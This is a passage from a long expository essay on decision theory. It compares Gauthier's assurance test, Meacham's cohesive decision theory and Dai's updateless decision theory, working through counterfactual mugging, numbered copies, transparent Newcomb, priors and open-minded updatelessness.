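and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent has already learned that the coin landed tails. If it updates, its credence in heads falls to 0 and the $10,000 drops out of the calculation. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An agent that updates in this way refuses under both CDT and EDT, since paying would neither cause anything good nor indicate it.

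An agent that knew about the game in advance could bind itself to pay, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the agent hears about the game only after the toss. The agent will also never meet Omega again, so it cannot pay in the hope of profiting from a later offer.

Dai models the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. The program has one branch for each side of the coin:

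| Output when Omega asks for $100 | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Omega doesn't ask the agent for money in the heads branch, but that branch contains Omega's prediction of what *S* would return if asked, so the agent must include the branch in the sum. Paying is better by the same $4,950.

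Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 *ex ante*. Each percentage point that paying adds to the chance that Omega predicts payment is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50. Dai's agent therefore pays if paying raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

An agent that updates might also pay if Omega predicts its choice by simulating it, because the agent might be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine this kind of reasoning in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If an agent in Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 that it is the predictor's simulation, then even under CDT one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box.

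The reasoning also applies to Nesov's case. An agent that hears "tails" might be a simulation that Omega is running because the coin landed heads. If its credence in this is 0.5, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But Cooper and colleagues find cases in which no reasonable view about whether one is a simulation always makes CDT compatible with the best *ex ante* policy. In these cases, the environment's response changes abruptly as the agent's policy changes.

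### Would an updateless agent always pay?

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

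One defender of paying replies that once Omega has appeared, its existence is practically certain, while No-mega remains very unlikely. Another commenter objects that this reply relies on updating, which the agent is not supposed to do. The objection is correct on this point. No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega, so the agent must give No-mega its prior probability even while talking to Omega. The agent should pay only if Omega's prior probability is sufficiently higher than No-mega's.

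Another commenter offers a more familiar version of Nesov's case. Only two tickets are left in a lottery, and one wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 on one for you, and it loses. Bob would like his money back. One reader would pay him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others doubt the cases are parallel, because you have a continuing friendship with Bob and nothing suggests that he would have kept the winnings from someone who would have refused to repay him.

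### The problem of the numbered copies

Dai often solved examples by finding the best function from inputs to outputs and returning its output for the current input. But the rule in the 2009 post considers only the output for the input received. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best function overall. In February 2010, Dai gave a counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

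Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or option B without communicating. If they choose different options, each receives $10. Otherwise, they receive nothing. Both copies want to maximize the total.

If the copies had received the same input, they would have been certain to return the same output. Since their inputs differ, copy 1's output does not settle what copy 2 will do. Let *t* be the probability, according to copy 1's mathematical intuition, that copy 2 will choose A, and suppose that this probability is the same whatever copy 1 chooses:

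- choosing A: (1 − *t*) × $20
- choosing B: *t* × $20

If *t* is 1/2, the options are tied for both copies. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. If each copy expects the other to choose A, both choose B and also get nothing.

Each copy would choose correctly if the mathematical intuition made copy 1 certain that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 would choose A. But the mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for estimating how programs run, and supplying it with these particular beliefs assumes the coordination that the rule is meant to achieve.

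The flaw also affects problems with a single best solution. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. It receives the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the opposite result. The best policy is to ask for $20 every time. Suppose, though, that after heads the agent has credence *q* that it would ask for $20 after tails, whatever it asks for now. Asking for $20 is then worth $20 × *q* and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − *q*), so the agent asks for $10 if *q* is below 1/3. If it has similar doubts after tails, it asks for $10 then too, so its doubts are correct.

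### Choosing the whole map

Dai's solution was to choose all the outputs together. The revised theory is UDT1.1, and the original is now called UDT1. McAllister gives the new formula, in which *f* is an input-output map, a function that assigns an output to every possible input:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The mathematical intuition now estimates how the world-programs would run if the algorithm implemented the whole map *f*. The agent finds the map with the highest total, *f*\*, without using its input *X*, and returns *f*\*(*X*).

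The numbered copies have four maps to compare:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps are still tied for best, but both copies now run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they take the first of the tied maps, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. In the coin problem, the agent similarly compares four maps. Always asking for $20 yields $20, always asking for $10 yields $10, and the two mixed maps yield nothing.

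The revision makes the search much larger. With two possible outputs, UDT1 compares two options whenever it receives an input. If the input can be any string of 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and UDT1.1 has to compare 2^1,024 maps. Dai's theory specifies which output is best, but not how a real machine might find it. McAllister adds that the agent has to find *f*\* only once, and can then look up its output for each new input.

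UDT1.1 coordinates copies with the same code and preferences. It does not settle what agents with different aims should do together, which was Gauthier's original problem. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* considers a similar rule, under which an AI gives the output its creator would have listed for the current input in an ideal table. Two people each build such an AI, and the AIs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the creators would defect in that game themselves, they would also want their AIs to defect, even when choosing a complete table of outputs.

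The revision also brought Dai's theory closer to Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which had always evaluated whole strategies and so never had UDT1's flaw. However, an input-output map can assign different outputs to two inputs even when they leave the agent with the same decision problem, and a comprehensive strategy cannot.

### Two separate features

An agent can be updateless without selecting policies. UDT1, for example, uses its prior to evaluate one output at a time. An agent could also do the reverse, updating on its input and then comparing whole maps using its new credences. The table shows how the four combinations handle Nesov's and Dai's cases, for an agent that is sure it is not a simulation.

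| Method | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| update, then choose an output | refuses | may fail to coordinate |
| update, then choose a map | refuses | coordinates |
| choose an output by the prior (UDT1) | pays | may fail to coordinate |
| choose a map by the prior (UDT1.1) | pays | coordinates |

As in transparent Newcomb, choosing among whole maps does not help an agent that has already updated, so the agent refuses to pay Omega. Updating does no harm in the numbered-copies problem, however. A copy that learns its number knows which of the two it is, but it can't rule out any of the four possible results, because both copies exist in the same world.

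Counterfactual mugging therefore tests updatelessness, and the numbered-copies problem tests policy selection. Neither feature makes a difference when there is no observation to respond to. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of two identical agents who play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each makes a single decision and sees nothing beforehand, so a policy consists of one act and there is nothing to update on.

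Because policy selection fails after updating, MacDermott and colleagues prefer to call the whole approach "updatelessness". But that name can mislead too, since UDT1 was already updateless and still needed Dai's correction.

### Policy selection as an advance

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) present policy selection as one of two recent insights that could help specify good decisions for highly capable AI systems. The other is that an agent should consider what would happen if its algorithm, not just one physical machine, produced a different output.

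Their main illustration is a case of blackmail. A researcher with an agent's source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, but will release it only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing would never have received the demand and would have lost nothing.

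Soares and Fallenstein also argue more generally that selecting a policy never does worse than updating first, and sometimes does better. Choosing the best act after each observation is itself a policy, so an agent that selects policies can always adopt it, while an agent that updates first cannot always do what the best policy prescribes. The argument holds when the comparison is *ex ante*. It would not persuade someone who judges an agent by what it can still gain, since refusing Omega after tails leaves the agent $100 richer than paying does.

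Soares and Fallenstein call theories that use policy selection "updateless" because the agent picks a policy before it updates. This treats policy selection and updatelessness as one feature. They also credit policy selection to the UDT of Dai's 2009 post, but under the rule in that post the agent chooses a single output. Dai didn't introduce the choice among whole maps from inputs to outputs until 2010.

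Soares and Fallenstein do not think policy selection is enough on its own. In another version of the blackmail case, the researcher obtained the agent's original source code before the agent could modify itself. A version of CDT that selects policies would still pay, because its policy cannot causally affect a prediction based on the earlier code. Soares and Fallenstein rely on their second insight to explain why the agent should refuse.

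A later post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses policy selection to deal with mathematical uncertainty, one of the problems Dai had left open. An agent can learn mathematical facts by calculating for longer, which changes its credences much as an observation does. In the proposal, the agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. The agent uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the better probabilities from a longer run. The post recommends this as a direct way around several difficulties, but expresses doubt that it offers the insight one would want from a real solution.

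### How later authors connected the proposals

Dai does not mention Gauthier or Meacham in the 2009 post, and presents the theory as a synthesis of the forum's discussions. The manuscript of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post appeared on 13 August. Meacham therefore had a complete rule for choosing whole strategies before Dai published either version of UDT.

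Some forum readers did make connections with earlier work. One comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* compares the case to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Another notes that a writer named Korff independently came up with the same case, and refers to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.

Soares and Fallenstein place Dai's idea "in the wake of" Gauthier's 1994 paper, which they describe as advocating global policy selection, and add that Meacham proposed a similar decision procedure. The comparison with Meacham is accurate for UDT1.1. Their description of Gauthier is less exact, because his two-expectation test can release an agent from a commitment that was the best policy *ex ante*. Soares and Fallenstein also say that a paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied policy selection to an infinite decision problem, but that paper defends Eve's decision to take every piece of the apple.

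Greene calls the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham "success-first" because they tie rationality closely to how well an agent can expect to do. He does not cite Dai, but he includes functional decision theory, a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, as a new member of the group. In a footnote, he says that its motivations seem to match those of Meacham's cohesive decision theory perfectly. Both theories aim to have agents act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, though Greene leaves open whether functional decision theory achieves this.

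Cooper and colleagues link the proposals through the *ex ante* perspective from which they evaluate acts, defined as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. They cite Gauthier's 1989 paper on Newcomb's problem and Meacham's 2010 paper for this perspective. Gauthier's 1989 paper is a better source for it than his 1994 paper because it predates the two-expectation test.

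Barnett develops a policy-based version of causal decision theory and compares it with Meacham's cohesive decision theory and a graphical version of UDT. Barnett treats the latter two as separate accounts, whereas Soares and Fallenstein mention Meacham's theory only as a procedure similar to Dai's.

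## Whether a commitment is needed, and from what moment a policy is judged

Gauthier, Meacham and Dai agree that an agent should sometimes pass up the act that is best given what it now believes, but they disagree about whether it must first commit itself. In his 1994 theory, Gauthier lets an agent pass up that act only if it has already given an assurance, formed an intention or adopted a general policy. Meacham's cohesive agent needs no "willpower, plans or foresight" and follows the best comprehensive strategy even if it never resolved to do so. Dai's agent likewise returns the output that the best map assigns to its input, even if it never planned for that input.

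Gauthier's procedure and the rules of Meacham and Dai give different results in a variant of the harvest case that none of the three discusses. Suppose Ben is such a good judge of character that he doesn't need an assurance. He helps Ann if and only if he foresees that she would help him in return. Once he has helped, nothing Ann has done is incompatible with leaving him to harvest alone, so under Gauthier's procedure she leaves him, because that act has the best consequences for her, worth 10. Ben foresees this and stays at home, and Ann gets 5. Under Meacham's and Dai's rules, Ann compares a policy of returning Ben's help, worth 8, with a policy of not returning it, worth 5, so she helps him even though she never said she would.

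Gauthier's principle that the rational way to deliberate is the one that makes life go best seems to favour the wider rule here, by 8 to 5. He presents his procedure as a first approximation that will need refinement, so he could extend it. But he explains why Ann should help after giving an assurance by saying that she could not have given it sincerely while intending to leave Ben on his own. That explanation does not apply if she has given no assurance.

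### Three cases after bad news

The proposals also judge a policy from different moments, so they can give different advice even to an agent that has made a commitment. Three cases show how. Gauthier analyzed the risky assurance, Dai analyzed counterfactual mugging, and Meacham analyzed transparent Newcomb. The other results below come from applying each rule to cases its author did not discuss. They use the evidential version of cohesive decision theory and the 2010 version of Dai's theory, UDT1.1, and assume that the prior matches the odds stated in each case.

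In the risky assurance, Ann has an 80% chance of getting 8 from returning Ben's help and a 20% chance of getting 0. Ben gets 9 if he doesn't help her, so he helps only if he expects more than 9 from helping.

| Ann returns Ben's help | What Ben expects from helping | Ben's choice | What Ann expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 10 | helps | 6.4 |
| only if she is lucky | 8 | declines | 5 |
| only if she is unlucky | 2 | declines | 5 |
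| never | 0 | declines | 5 |

Ben helps Ann, and she turns out to be unlucky. The best policy is to always return his help, so under Meacham's and Dai's rules she helps him and gets 0. Gauthier's test doesn't require her to return the help, so if she followed it, Ben would decline to help her and she would end up with 5.

The *ex ante* rules do not favour every risky assurance. If Ann's chance of being lucky were 0.5, always returning Ben's help would be worth 4. She would do better with a policy under which Ben would not help her.

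In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails. Nesov's agent has made no commitment, so under Gauthier's procedure it takes the better act and keeps its money. Suppose instead that it knew about the game beforehand and sincerely resolved to pay. After tails, honouring the resolution would leave it with −$100, whereas it would have had $0 without the resolution, so Gauthier's test still allows it to refuse. An agent that can foresee this cannot sincerely resolve to pay, so Omega predicts a refusal and the game is worth nothing to the agent. Under Meacham's and Dai's rules, the agent pays the $100 because the policy of paying is worth $4,950.

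In the standard version of transparent Newcomb, the agent takes both boxes under all three rules when box B is empty, so the rules conflict only in Meacham's version. In that version, with a 99% accurate predictor, always taking only box B has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for the best policy that takes both boxes when box B is empty. Under Meacham's and Dai's rules, the agent therefore takes only box B even when it sees that the box is empty.

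Taking only the empty box again fails Gauthier's test. Suppose the agent had sincerely resolved to take one box whatever it saw. Keeping the resolution when the box is empty leaves it with $0, but without the resolution it could have expected about $11,000, so it may take both boxes and collect the $1,000. If the box is full, keeping the resolution yields $1,000,000 and easily passes the test. An agent that uses the test can therefore resolve to take only that box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. This is the best policy in the standard version, where it is worth $990,010. In Meacham's version, the predictor leaves the box empty for such an agent, which gets only $1,000.

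| Situation | Result of complying | Result of refusing | Expected result with no commitment | Gauthier's test | Cohesive decision theory and UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is unlucky after Ben helps | 0 | 10 | 5 | refuse | comply |
| Omega asks for $100 after tails | −$100 | $0 | $0 | refuse | comply |
| Box B is empty, in Meacham's version | $0 | $1,000 | about $11,000 | refuse | comply |

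"Complying" means following the policy that is best *ex ante*. In all three cases, complying leaves the agent worse off than if they had made no commitment, which is the one kind of loss that Gauthier's test rules out. As a result, an agent who accepts the test cannot sincerely make the commitment beforehand, when it would have been a good bet.

### A repeated mugging

Gauthier allows a general policy to justify acts that would fail the test on their own. No author applies this to counterfactual mugging, but the extension is straightforward. Suppose Omega plays the game many times with an agent that knows this and adopts a policy of always paying. After five heads and five tails, the agent has won $50,000 and paid $500, with each win covering a hundred payments. The eleventh toss lands tails. Paying will leave the agent $49,400 ahead, and without the policy it would have nothing, so paying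 now passes Gauthier's test.

Suppose there will be exactly ten games and the agent has won none of the first nine. If the last toss lands tails, paying would leave the agent worse off than if it had never adopted the policy, so it would refuse. Omega foresees this, so it would give the agent nothing if the toss landed heads. An agent that reaches the ninth game without a win therefore has no future gains to make up for a payment, and it would refuse there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier game, including the first, so the agent never wins anything.

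A broader policy would avoid the problem. Suppose the agent has a policy of honouring every commitment that was worth making, and has already gained $1,000 from dealing with other people. That covers ten payments in a row, so the agent would pay from the first game onwards, and Omega would reward it whenever the coin landed heads. For a single mugging, a gain of $100 would be enough.

On this account, whether the agent should pay Omega depends on how well its other commitments have turned out, which seems irrelevant to the merits of paying. Under Meacham's and Dai's rules, past gains make no difference, and there is no counterpart to Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats. If Omega asked for $1,000,000 after tails and offered $100,000,000 after heads, a policy of paying would be worth $49,500,000 if each dollar counts equally. Under their rules, the agent would pay even if doing so ruined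 it, while an agent with $1,000 of past gains would fail Gauthier's test.

### Why Gauthier stopped deferring to earlier deliberation

Gauthier once held a view that implies Ann should help Ben after her bad luck. On that view, it is rational to honour a commitment if making it was rational given what the agent knew at the time. The agent may reconsider only if circumstances turn out very different from those it envisaged, or if it comes to think its original reasons were bad.

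Neither exception covers a risk that the agent foresaw. Gauthier points out that a threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose the agent gains 10 if the threat succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and the chance of success is 30%. The threat's expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. If the threat fails, the agent is in the situation it expected, and its original reasoning was sound. On the earlier view, the agent should therefore carry out the threat.

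Gauthier now argues that the failure still matters because of what the agent has learned from it. When the agent made the threat, it believed that threatening was its best course of action. It now knows that the threat made its life go worse. Carrying out the threat would disregard this knowledge, and Gauthier asks how doing so could be rationally related to the aim of living as well as possible.

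Ann gets no such news from an ordinary assurance, because she has to honour it only if it has worked. Gauthier's argument therefore does not lead back to act selection. The agent may still honour a commitment when breaking it would leave the agent better off, as long as the whole course of action, judged by what the agent now knows, has gone better than making no commitment would have.

Meacham or Dai could object that this argument confuses the belief that the threat had the highest expected value with the belief that it would actually turn out for the best. The threat's failure does not show that the first belief is false, and an agent who gave the threat a 30% chance of success never held the second. Similarly, an agent in counterfactual mugging who sees tails learns that it has lost the toss, but not that paying was a bad policy.

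Gauthier can accept the distinction and still ask why an agent should care more about the quality of a past bet than about how its life is going. He is less sure than he once was that maximizing expected utility is the only rational way to choose under risk, but he says the same problem arises for other plausible methods.

The disagreement is hard to settle because Ann's own evaluation changes over time:

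| When Ann evaluates | What she compares |
|---|---|
| before giving the assurance | 6.4 with an unconditional assurance, 5 without one |
| after Ben has helped, before she knows her luck | 6.4 from honouring it, 10 from breaking it |
| after bad luck | 0 from honouring it, 10 from breaking it, 5 if she had never given it |

Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged at every one of these moments. His new theory fails at the first moment, because it prevents her from giving an assurance that would benefit her. His earlier view fails at the end. An agent who always deferred to her earlier deliberation would have to carry out an apocalyptic threat while knowing that it led to disaster, because deferring was best as judged from the beginning.

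Gauthier settles on a compromise in which an agent's reasons must both connect its acts with its aim, as judged when it acts, and respect the commitments that help it achieve that aim. Meacham and Dai give up the first requirement, since they evaluate a policy only by the prior.

### Why follow initial credences?

Meacham reports that several people raised a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory. They asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable according to its initial credences instead of its current ones.

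Meacham replies that the complaint is hard to state without assuming what it is meant to prove. If "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by the agent's current credences, the complaint assumes act selection. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows the theory *is* doing what is reasonable according to its current credences. The complaint might instead be a request for evidence that the theory is correct. Meacham answers that the theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice, and that in several cases its advice is arguably more appealing than act selection's.

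This is a good reply to a defender of act selection, but it doesn't answer Gauthier. He also rejects act selection, so he isn't assuming it when he objects that an agent should not ignore the discovery that its commitment has made its life worse. To answer him, Meacham has to rely on intuitions about cases, some of which support his theory and some of which count against it. Under the theory, Eve may stay in the Garden of Eden, but under its evidential form, an agent must also walk away with an empty box when $1,000 is in plain view.

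Another defence starts from what agents would do if they could commit themselves. Before Omega's toss, an agent that uses act selection may want to bind itself to pay, but after tails it refuses. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, counts this as instability. Soto calls a decision theory stable if an agent who follows it acts the same way whether or not it can commit itself in advance.

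In the discussion below the post, Sylvester Kollin points out that an agent who selects acts doesn't have to act against its plan. A "sophisticated" agent predicts that it will refuse to pay after tails, plans accordingly, and then follows the plan. Dai answers that before the toss such an agent would still rewrite itself, if it could, into one that pays. Kollin connects this with Meacham's idea of a self-recommending rule, and agrees that sophisticated choice seems to undermine itself. But he suggests that Soto's definition begs the question, because it leaves open whether needing a commitment is a defect. Someone who thinks that paying after tails is irrational can accept that committing to it beforehand would have been useful.

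### Choosing the prior

Judging policies *ex ante* has a cost that act selection avoids. CDT and EDT can advise an agent on the basis of its current credences, although CDT also needs information about causes. Meacham's and Dai's rules need a prior as well, and the advice can depend on which one the agent uses. In counterfactual mugging, let *h* be the prior probability of heads. Paying is the better policy if

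*h* × $10,000 > (1 − *h*) × $100,

which is true when *h* is above about 0.01.

The most literal choice is the credences the agent actually began with. Suppose two machines each meet Omega after the coin lands tails. The first began operating before the toss and gave heads a probability of 0.5. The second began operating afterwards, with the result already in its memory, so its first credence in heads was 0. They now have the same information and face the same request, but judged by their first credences, the first should pay and the second should refuse. Meacham is uncomfortable with this choice for a related reason, which is that it seems arbitrary to give special authority to an agent's first credences rather than, for example, its last.

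Meacham prefers ur-priors, which presuppose no evidence. If the ur-prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, both machines should pay. Objective Bayesians think that everyone should have the same ur-prior, whereas subjective Bayesians allow agents to have different ones. This disagreement matters because the ur-prior also determines whether the agent is more likely to meet Omega or No-mega.

A third option, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Cohesive decision theory would then resemble "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which define the right act by the reactions of an ideally informed and impartial judge. The difficulty then becomes deciding what the agent's situation includes. If it includes having learned that the coin landed tails, an ideal subject might begin with a credence of 0 in heads, in which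 case the agent should refuse.

In Dai's 2009 theory, the prior comes from the agent's preferences, not its past. An agent that cares very little about worlds where the coin landed heads can therefore refuse to pay without making a factual mistake.

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, has since raised a problem for this approach involving indexical values, which depend on the agent's own position in the world, such as wanting good things for oneself in particular and not for a perfect copy. An agent with such values would have reason to change them, and UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent has none. People do seem to have them, and someone who cares specially about what happens to her in the branch where she finds herself has an obvious motive for refusing Omega.

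### A prior that lacks mathematical knowledge

Even an agent with no evidence about the world might know some mathematics, and this creates a further choice. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and picked that digit without knowing its value. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the odd case. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 for an agent that has not calculated the digit and gives each case a probability of 0.5.

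An ordinary probability function, however, gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If the digit is odd, an ur-prior of this kind assigns that fact a probability of 1 from the start, and paying only loses $100. The prior can support paying only if it assigns a probability below 1 to some mathematical truth that the agent could work out or may already know.

Abram Demski's 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* was an early attempt to specify such a prior. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and chooses its policy using the resulting rough probabilities, so it pays Omega if the digit is too hard to predict that early.

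The problem is deciding how early to choose. If the agent waits too long, it will already know the digit and will refuse to pay. If it chooses too soon, its probabilities will be unreliable and it may settle on a foolish policy. Demski notes that an agent whose prior is ignorant enough to make it pay when the digit is easy to compute must also take stranger possibilities seriously. The agent should choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the critical fact, but Demski has no principled way to find that moment. The post calls the whole method a "dirty trick", although one that handles more problems at once than its rivals.

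One reader suggests letting an even earlier stage of the algorithm decide how to use the early stage. The person who replied prefers to follow human intuitions about which facts a policy should ignore, because an agent that ignores too much could end up serving beings that do not exist, while ignoring too little could make it miss opportunities to cooperate.

Another case in the post concerns an agent's knowledge of its own existence. A creator wants someone to plant flowers, and runs an agent only after checking that it will do so. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting flowers reduces that value by 3. The policy of planting is worth 7, and the policy of not planting is worth 0 because an agent with that policy would never exist. Once the agent takes its existence for granted, not planting is worth 10.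 To choose the better policy, it must evaluate its options from a standpoint where it does not yet know that it exists. If the early stage includes its sensory data, the agent could learn from the data that it exists.

### Possibilities the agent had not considered

Under Demski's proposal, the agent cannot revise its policy after the early stage, even if it later discovers that its first assumptions were naive. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) examine a particularly serious form of this problem, in which an agent is unaware of a possibility rather than merely considering it unlikely. Updating by conditional probability cannot correct the omission, because if the agent is certain that one of two hypotheses is true and then thinks of a third, the third still has a probability of 0 after updating.

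Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The predictor moves first but foresees how Alice will respond. She gets 0 if it swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would dare whatever it did. Alice therefore adopts a policy of always daring and expects to get 0.

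To Alice's surprise, the predictor dares. It now occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever she does. A *closed-minded* agent ignores this thought and keeps to its original policy. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the beginning if it had been aware of this possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

Let *p* be the probability of a crazy predictor in Alice's revised prior. Always daring is worth −10*p*, and swerving if the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 0.1. If she considers the two types equally likely, always daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

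Open-mindedness protects an agent from the effects of leaving something out of its prior, but not from bad luck. Alice can revise her prior, but she does not update the revised prior on what she has just seen. Suppose she decides that *p* should have been 0.05. Daring is then worth −0.5, so she dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy and she is about to crash. The *ex ante* rules accept the same kind of loss in the cases of Ann's bad luck, Omega's request and the empty box.

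It also gives other agents a way to exploit Alice. If a normal predictor knows that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare so that she thinks of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant in which she revises her policy only if this would not make her exploitable. She would then have to keep daring, which has an expected payoff of −5 if the two types are equally likely. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

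Readers of *Open-minded updatelessness* disagreed about how much this achieves. One had earlier described "commitment races", in which each agent hurries to commit before its rivals do, and so before it has thought carefully. This reader objects that open-minded agents would still race, because each could try to influence its rivals' priors by acting in ways the rivals had never imagined. The reply is that such behaviour can only make an agent aware of possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the start. Alice would have chosen her policy of swerving with full awareness, so her open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along. This answers the charge that she is acting irrationally, but it does not prevent commitment races.

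The same discussion links the proposal to Meacham's cohesive decision theory. An agent could treat its ur-prior as the prior it should have had with greater awareness, and replace it whenever it thinks of something new. The theory would then recommend much the same behaviour as open-minded updatelessness.

Neither approach specifies how to set the new prior. One suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, is to preserve the ratios between the old probabilities. If Alice had given two hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a third 0.5, the first two would fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Macé and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but note other philosophers' objection that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence for one of the old hypotheses over another. They also leave open what an agent should do after discovering a better principle for choosing priors.

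### Has the prior too much authority?

An updateless agent's prior keeps its influence however much the agent learns. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, warns that an agent that maximizes expected utility by a fixed prior does well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, but in some senses does not learn.

A comment on Demski's 2024 post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a version of the objection. If an updateless agent's prior is broad enough to include many strange possibilities, the agent may spend its life obeying imaginary gods. A reply points out that an agent that updates can have the same problem. If it begins with a high credence that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, it may avoid apples all its life.

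The parallel is partial. No observation during the agent's life counts against the god in the reply, so updating does not help. But many other gods would leave traces, and an agent that updates can stop obeying them once it finds no traces. An updateless agent has to keep considering those that would reward it, in worlds where they exist, for what it does in worlds where they don't.

Soto's criticism is similar but concerns dealings between agents. In the discussion below the 2024 post, Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to avoid learning, because they respond to new information as their past selves would have wanted, so it cannot harm them. Soto agrees, and says the real difficulty is deciding in advance which acts should depend on which information. Letting an act depend on what a rival does allows an agent to respond well, but may also let the rival manipulate it.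 Agents with different priors will make different decisions about which acts should depend on which information, and may end up in conflict.

Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and only wants to maximize expected utility by it. Soto's criticism is that such agents may do worse on average in complicated environments, because a bad prior can trap them. Gauthier's objection would apply even with a perfect prior, since he thinks it matters that a commitment has turned out badly.

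One commenter proposes, as a compromise, that the agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. It could then think as carefully as it liked and still get the benefits of paying Omega when the coin is ordinary. It would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit of π, but the commenter accepts this loss because such cases seem rare. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and worries that rivals who don't follow this rule could exploit an agent that does.

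Dai no longer presents UDT as a solution to these problems. By 2023 Dai was unsure whether the theory was on the right track, and thought its main achievement might be showing how many difficulties decision theory has. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

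## What changes when a different policy is supposed

Even with an agreed prior, an agent can't rank its policies until it decides what else would be different under each one. The tables above use assumed answers. In their figures for Newcomb's problem, box B has a 99% chance of being full under a policy of one-boxing and a 1% chance under a policy of two-boxing. Someone who thinks the agent has no influence over box B will reject those figures, whether the options are policies or acts.

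There are at least four ways to decide what varies with the policy. In a causal evaluation, only what the policy would cause varies. In an evidential evaluation, everything the policy would be evidence for varies, whether or not the policy causes it. A logical evaluation treats the policy as the output of a program, so whatever would follow if the program gave that output varies, including the behaviour of its copies and of accurate models of it. Gauthier relies on a narrower connection, in which what varies is what other people believe about the agent's intentions and what they do as a result. Ben helps Ann because he can tell that she sincerely intends to return his help. This connection is causal, but it begins only once she has the intention.

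### A prediction made before the agent is born

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the agent is born. Meacham uses this case only against CDT, but the two versions of cohesive decision theory also give different verdicts on it.

The causal version images the agent's initial credences on each strategy. If the most similar worlds where the agent follows a strategy share the same history up to the agent's birth, box B has the same contents whichever strategy is supposed, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as it is under CDT. The evidential version instead conditions the initial credences on each strategy. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, however long ago the predictor made her prediction.

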